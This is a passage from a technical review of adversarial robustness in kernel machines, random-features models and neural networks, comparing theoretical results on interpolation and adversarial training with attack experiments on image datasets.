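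Few experiments appear to move one network from lazy to rich training and measure its robustness. *Robustness in deep learning* compares two-layer networks on MNIST with either He initialization or initial weights of standard deviation $1/k^2$. After 50 passes through the data, the weights in the networks with the small initialization had moved much further relative to their initial size. Random perturbations also changed these networks' outputs clearly less, and the change kept shrinking with width. The paper shows these results only as curves. The measure does not correct for the size of the outputs, which may differ between the two initializations, so the comparison doesn't establish that the richly trained networks are harder to attack.

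Wang and colleagues used adversarial attacks in their experiments on two handwritten digits. But the extra weight movement that made their networks robust also let training cancel the steep initial function, so the gain in robustness may not come from better features. Dohmatob and Bietti compare all the regimes, but the flatter models in their comparison had simply learned less.

Chou and colleagues come closest to a controlled sweep, scaling the output of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 to move each network gradually from lazy to rich training on images. They find that the internal representations of different classes become easier to separate as training gets richer. However, they measure separation among the last layer's activations, not how far an image has to move before its prediction changes. In the cluster theorems, a network can separate the classes almost perfectly even though a short step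 in input space flips nearly every prediction.

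## Partial fitting, adversarial training and attacks on real data

Most of the fragility results so far concern models that fit every label. In practice, people often fit the labels less closely by adding a penalty or stopping early, and some train on attacked inputs. These methods usually make a model flatter, but they don't always move its decision boundary further from the data. Researchers also disagree about whether extra random features help against attacks.

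### What a ridge penalty changes

A ridge penalty $\lambda$ replaces $K^{-1}$ with $(K + n\lambda I)^{-1}$. The model then fits a fraction $e/(e + n\lambda)$ of the labels' component along each eigenvector of $K$, where $e$ is the eigenvalue. This fraction is smallest for the components with small eigenvalues, which need the largest coefficients to fit exactly.

For coin-toss labels in 1,000 dimensions, unit-norm inputs and a linear model, random matrix theory gives these values:

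| Examples | $n\lambda$ | Training error | Gradient norm | Distance to a sign change at a training input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.27 | 4.9 | 0.099 |
| 900 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0.011 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 33 | 0.023 |
| 900 | 1 | 0.43 | 13 | 0.031 |

With 100 examples, all the eigenvalues are fairly close to 1, so the penalty mostly shrinks the outputs, which halves the gradient but hardly moves the decision boundary. With 900 examples, some eigenvalues are close to zero, and reducing the fit by 12% cuts the gradient by almost two thirds and doubles the distance. At new inputs, the median distance is 0.021 in every row.

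### The best estimator that stays close to every label

A penalty is only one way to fit less closely. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) examines how robust any method can be if its predictions must stay within $\delta$ of every training label. The paper keeps the dimension $d$ fixed, spreads the inputs fairly evenly over the unit cube and assumes a target of smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta \le 1$, this means that the target changes by at most a constant times $r^\beta$ over a distance $r$. Adversarial risk is measured by comparing the prediction at an input that an attack has moved by up to $r$ with the target at the original input.

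For the hardest target in this class, the best achievable adversarial risk is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} \;+\; n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} \;+\; \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\lVert x_i - x\rVert \le r} \big(|\varepsilon_i| - \delta\big)_+^2\, dx,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the label noise and $(t)_+$ means $\max(t,0)$. The first term reflects how much the target itself changes within the attacker's reach, and the second is the usual error of learning from $n$ noisy examples. Methods that are free to ignore individual labels pay only these two. The integral is the price of fitting.

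To prove the lower bound, Peng and Yang take a target that is zero everywhere, so each label is pure noise. A prediction within $\delta$ of the label $\varepsilon_i$ has size at least $|\varepsilon_i| - \delta$, and the attacker moves to the training input within reach where this bound is largest. For the matching upper bound, they start from a good estimator that doesn't interpolate and change it only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training inputs. These changes barely affect ordinary test error, so an interpolating estimator can have low test error and still be vulnerable to attack.

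For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\zeta$, the price depends on the tolerance $\delta$:

- If $\delta$ is above a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, fitting costs nothing in order of magnitude. But the largest of $n$ noise values is itself of order $\zeta\sqrt{\log n}$, or around $4\zeta$ for 10,000 examples, so with this much tolerance even the noiseless target would count as fitting the data.
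- If $\delta$ is at least a constant but grows like a smaller power of $\log n$, and $r$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, the risk falls more slowly than any power of $n$.
- If $\delta$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\zeta$, the extra term is of order $nr^d$ while that number is small. It is at least a constant once $nr^d$ is of order 1, and of order $\log(nr^d)$ once $nr^d$ exceeds a multiple of $\log n$. Always predicting zero is then safer.

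Hou and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth for an interpolating tangent-kernel network, and Peng and Yang's theorem extends it to every method. More data puts more noisy labels within the attacker's reach, so for a fixed $r$ an interpolating method can get worse as its training set grows. Peng and Yang's corollary for neural networks requires the mean squared training error to be at most of order $\zeta^2/n$, which is far stricter than memorization.

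### Simulations and a dataset of cars

Peng and Yang simulated the one-dimensional case with 80 examples on an interval of length 4, where an attack of length 0.05 has about two training inputs within reach. For the target $x^3 - x$, the median adversarial risks were:

| Method | No attack | $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial fit, no interpolation | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| The same fit, moved to within about 0.9 of every label | 0.07 | 0.20 |
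| The same fit, moved to within 0.3 of every label | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Local polynomial fit that interpolates | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Label of the nearest training input | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| ReLU network with the smallest weights that interpolate | 0.82 | 2.64 |

The interpolating local polynomial fit is nearly as accurate as the best method when there is no attack, but about five times worse under attack. For another target and $r = 0.1$, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples lowered the non-interpolating fit's risk from 0.19 to 0.12 but raised the interpolating fit's risk from 1.23 to 2.25.

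They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of 392 cars. When the network used only weight and horsepower, the ordinary test error rose by 14% between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, while the error under an attack of size 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The error under attack was lowest after 20 passes, and the ordinary error was lowest after 30. With seven predictors, the late rise was less pronounced.

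This mechanism matters less in high dimension. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to $r$, the region they can reach has volume about $(2r)^d$. With 10,000 evenly spread inputs, that region contains one on average when $r$ is 0.005 for $d = 2$, 0.13 for $d = 7$ and 0.49 for $d = 784$. Changing each pixel by 0.49 would be enough to turn any image grey. Real images are not evenly spread, so the last figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that small attacks on images don't work by reaching a mislabelled training example.

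### Interpolation without label noise

With noiseless labels the integral vanishes, but interpolation can still increase adversarial risk. Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, derive this risk for the minimum-norm linear interpolator in high dimension and show that it is lower for regularized fits. They prove that avoiding interpolation helps in both linear regression and linear classification.

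A regression example shows why. Suppose $y = w_0^\top x$ with $\lVert w_0\rVert = 1$, and we have 500 noiseless examples with Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions. The interpolator recovers half of $w_0$'s squared length. For a fitted weight vector $\hat w$, an attack of length $r$ adds $r\lVert\hat w\rVert$ to the absolute error at every input. With $r = 0.5$, about 1.6% of an input's norm, the interpolator's mean squared error rises from 0.50 to 1.02. If we halve its outputs, it no longer fits the labels, and its error is 0.63 without the attack but only 0.88 with it. Interpolation does not make this trade-off because it minimizes only the training error without attacks.

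Halving the outputs doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so the gain in classification has to come from changing the weight vector's direction.

### Adversarial training as a penalty

For a kernel model, adversarial training is hard to carry out exactly, because finding the worst perturbation of each training input means maximizing a nonlinear function. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb the feature vector $\Phi(x_i)$ instead, by up to a length $\rho$. The worst case then has a closed form, and training minimizes

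$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|y_i - f(x_i)| + \rho\,\lVert f\rVert_K\big)^2.$$

The resulting objective looks like ridge regression with the norm moved inside the square. It bounds from above the loss under any input attack that moves the features by at most $\rho$, so a small value of this bound guarantees some robustness at the training inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, unlike a ridge penalty, $\rho$ can be set without knowing the noise level.

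Unlike ridge regression, this kind of training can still end in exact interpolation. The absolute value has a kink at zero, and leaving a label slightly unfitted pays off only if it reduces the norm enough. Comparing the two effects shows that the minimum-norm interpolator remains optimal as long as

$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\hat f\rVert_K}{n\,\max_i |c_i|}, \qquad c = K^{-1}y.$$

For the linear model with 100 coin tosses in 1,000 dimensions, the features are the inputs, and the right-hand side is about 0.05. Adversarial training with attacks shorter than this changes nothing.

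### Adversarially trained random features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculate how adversarial training affects an RF model as its width grows. Inputs are standard Gaussian, and labels are $y = w_0^\top x + \varepsilon$ with $\lVert w_0\rVert = 1$ and noise of variance $\zeta^2$. The hidden weights are random unit vectors, and the activation is a ReLU shifted to have mean zero. Training minimizes the squared error under the worst attack of length $r$ on each training input, and the model is then tested on new inputs under the same kind of attack. The numbers $n$, $d$ and $k$ grow in proportion.

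The first of the derivation's four steps is to find the worst attack. One perturbation can't line up with many random hidden weight vectors at once, so it changes most of the values $w_j^\top x$ by only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ and switches very few neurons on or off. The model is therefore nearly linear over the attack, so the worst attack adds $r\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$ to the absolute error.

They next show that the gradient norm is nearly the same at almost all training inputs, so a single number $\gamma$ that depends on the output weights $\theta$ can replace it. As in Dohmatob's formula for the gradient energy, $\gamma^2$ is close to $\tfrac14\lVert W^\top\theta\rVert^2 + \tfrac14\lVert\theta\rVert^2$.

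The third step replaces the nonlinear features with $\tfrac12 Wx + 0.30\,u$, where $u$ is fresh Gaussian noise for each input. This Gaussian equivalence leaves the adversarial risk unchanged in the limit, and the risk becomes

$$M^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;r\,\gamma\,M + r^2\gamma^2, \qquad M^2 = \zeta^2 + \big\lVert \tfrac12 W^\top\theta - w_0\big\rVert^2 + 0.09\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $M^2$ is the ordinary test error. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes reduces the training problem to an optimization over five numbers, which a computer solves quickly. The predictions matched the results of gradient descent with $d = 100$ and $n = 300$.

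Without an attack, the test error peaks at $k = n$ and is lowest for infinitely wide models. With three examples per dimension, noiseless labels and $r$ up to 0.5, however, the adversarial risk is lowest at a finite width above $n$ and then rises as the model gets wider. For $r = 0.1$, noisy labels and at least ten examples per dimension, the best model can have fewer neurons than examples. For $r \ge 1$, the risk rises with width and then falls, but it always stays above $1 + \zeta^2$, the risk of always predicting zero.

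That last finding is less serious than it sounds because the attack moves the input but not the label, so even the true function $w_0^\top x$ has a positive adversarial risk. Without noise, this risk is $r^2$, which at $r = 1$ is no better than predicting zero. With $\zeta^2 = 0.5$ and the same $r$, it is 2.6, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero.

### Why the widest models do worse

The formulas for the equivalent Gaussian model also explain why more neurons eventually hurt. Suppose $k > n + d$. Training can then choose output weights with $W^\top\theta = 0$, which remove the linear part of the model, and fit every label with the nonlinear part alone, that is, with spikes at the training inputs. The shortest such $\theta$ leads to a training loss of about

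$$r^2\,\frac{1+\zeta^2}{1 - 2/\pi}\;\frac{n}{k - n - d}.$$

If the linear part of a model has weight vector $q = \tfrac12 W^\top\theta$, the model's gradient norm is at least $\lVert q\rVert$, so its training loss is at least $r^2\lVert q\rVert^2$. Training minimizes this loss, so $\lVert q\rVert^2$ is at most the expression above divided by $r^2$. With three examples per dimension, noiseless labels and 100 neurons per example, $\lVert q\rVert$ is at most 0.17, compared with 1 for the target.

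As the width grows further, the linear part disappears and the adversarial risk tends to $1 + \zeta^2$ for any fixed $r > 0$. This fits the curves that Hassani and Javanmard report, which rise towards that value for weak attacks and fall towards it for strong ones. The widest models are not steep. They fit the training labels with spikes broad enough to withstand the training attacks, and their predictions are close to zero at new inputs, which are nearly perpendicular to the training inputs.

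### Attacks on kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of attacks on kernel models in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. They trained kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and support vector machines, mainly with the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert/\sigma)$. For comparison, they trained fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet and the much larger WideResNet.

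The main datasets were FashionMNIST (photographs of clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). Each type of model used the settings that were most accurate on clean validation images. The reported figure is the model's worse result under two attacks, each of which followed the gradient of the loss for many steps.

For attacks that change every pixel by at most the stated fraction of its range, these were the percentages of FashionMNIST test images still classified correctly:

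| Model, trained without attacks | Clean | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel, logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 |
| Laplacian kernel, support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 |
| Laplacian kernel, ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| Gaussian kernel, support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 |
| 50,000 Gaussian random features | 89.7 | 42.9 | 6.9 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 |
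| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The kernel machines lose accuracy much more slowly than the networks as the attack gets stronger. Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are consistently more robust than ordinarily trained networks, but on the other two datasets this depends on the strength of the attack. On KMNIST at 8/255, WideResNet classified 95.0% correctly, LeNet 87.3% and Laplacian ridge regression 86.7%. At 20/255 the order was reversed, with Laplacian ridge regression at 69.5%, LeNet at 57.6% and WideResNet at 30.7%.

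Some kernel machines outperformed adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST, under attacks of size 40/255, logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. However, the LeNet had been trained only against weaker attacks, of size 16/255.

The kernel machines' advantage shrinks on harder data. Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four pairs, by up to four percentage points, but LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines or more so. On the Adult census dataset, the fully connected network was clearly more robust than the kernel machines.

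### Kernel machines that learn features

Yadav and colleagues also tested recursive feature machines, which are kernel machines that learn which input directions matter. They replace $K(x, x')$ with $K(\sqrt{M}x, \sqrt{M}x')$ and, after each fit, set

$$M = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

The next kernel stretches the input space along the directions in which the current model is steepest. This can improve accuracy, but it may make the next model more sensitive to changes along those directions.

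On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, learning features raised the clean accuracy of a Gaussian kernel machine from 62.6% to 82.5%. The feature-learning version was also slightly more accurate under attacks of size 2/255 (56.6% against 53.9%), but less accurate at 8/255 (21.3% against 34.4%). Laplacian kernel machines became less robust with more rounds of feature learning. Yadav and colleagues' description of the feature-learning machines as nearly as robust as the original ones holds on FashionMNIST, but not under the stronger attacks on SVHN.

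### More random features and the Laplacian exception

Yadav and colleagues used 5,000 and 20,000 random features for two-class tasks, and between 10,000 and 60,000 for ten-class tasks. With a Gaussian kernel, accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs rose steadily with the number of features. With enough features, the models were in many cases more robust than LeNet and the fully connected networks.

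Laplacian random features behaved differently. On KMNIST, a model with 50,000 of them seemed extremely robust, with 84.6% accuracy under a gradient attack at a perturbation size of 8/255. The SPSA attack, which estimates the slope by comparing outputs at nearby inputs instead of using the model's gradient, reduced accuracy to 30.1%. At 20/255, accuracy was 81.1% under the gradient attack and 8.6% under SPSA. This is gradient masking, in which the gradient exists but is a poor guide to where the output changes.

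The likely cause is the distribution of the hidden weights. A random-features approximation of the Laplacian kernel draws them from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, so a few neurons oscillate extremely fast. Their slopes dominate the gradient but reverse after a tiny step. Because Cauchy variables have infinite variance, adding neurons doesn't average out the random error in the gradient as it does with Gaussian weights. This may also be why the robustness of Laplacian models trained with the squared loss varied erratically with the number of features.

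### How far the results conflict

Hassani and Javanmard's 2022 result concerns adversarial training. Yadav and colleagues write that their own results "call into question the practical validity" of that finding, and they suspect its assumption that inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. But they trained their random-features models on clean images. The theory predicts that more features help an ordinarily trained model. Hassani and Javanmard's curves for ordinary training have the lowest test error at infinite width, and the gradient of a minimum-norm RF model also falls with width before levelling off.

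The ranges of width also hardly overlap. FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST each have 60,000 training images, so the ten-class models had at most about one feature per image, and the curse mostly appears above that ratio. Only the two-class models with 20,000 features, trained on about 12,000 images, had clearly more features than examples, but they used a tuned ridge penalty, which tends to remove the peak in the gradient at $k = n$.

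Yadav and colleagues ran a closer test by adversarially training a Gaussian kernel machine, which corresponds to infinitely many random features. On Hassani and Javanmard's data, such a model would predict almost nothing at new inputs. On KMNIST, it correctly classified 88.4% of clean images and 82.4% under attacks of size 20/255, and adversarial training made the kernel machines more robust. These results don't test the theorem, because Yadav and colleagues used a different loss, an approximation of the attack and a norm penalty. But they suggest that the prediction for very wide models fails on images.

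The geometry of the data probably explains much of the difference. A new photograph of a shirt is much closer to some of the training shirts than two random vectors are to each other. A spike around a training image therefore covers new images of the same class, so a model that fits the data with spikes can generalize. The labels are also far less noisy than in the theory, where the noise variance is often half the variance of the target.

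Kernel width matters for a similar reason. Under the linearized formulas, a Gaussian kernel interpolator fitted to 100 coin-toss labels on unit-norm inputs in 1,000 dimensions has a gradient norm at new inputs of about 9.1 for $\sigma = 2$, 5.8 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.7 for $\sigma = 0.5$. The norm falls because a narrow kernel has almost no linear part. Yadav and colleagues found that narrower Laplacian kernels generally withstood strong attacks better but were often less accurate on clean data. The ridge penalty made little difference unless it was large.

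The studies also use different measures. Shrinking a model's outputs reduces its adversarial squared error but does not improve its accuracy under attack. A kernel model can tolerate a larger gradient on images, where its outputs are often close to the correct label, than on coin-toss labels, where its outputs at new inputs are close to zero. Bombari and colleagues measured gradients in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their finding that tanh models stay sensitive at every width is compatible with good accuracy under attack. Yadav and colleagues estimated the distance to the decision boundary by searching for the smallest successful attack on each of several hundred images per dataset. On KMNIST, the median smallest attack was nearly twice as large for kernel logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks.

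All these figures depend on the attacks having found the worst perturbations. SPSA was weaker than the gradient attacks for every model except the Laplacian random features, which Yadav and colleagues take as evidence against gradient masking. This evidence is limited because SPSA estimates the slope from pairs of inputs very close together, so, like a gradient attack, it can fail where the output is nearly flat. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but consider this unlikely. Attacks that transfer adversarial examples from another model, or search using only the predicted class, would be a more independent check because they don't depend on local slopes.
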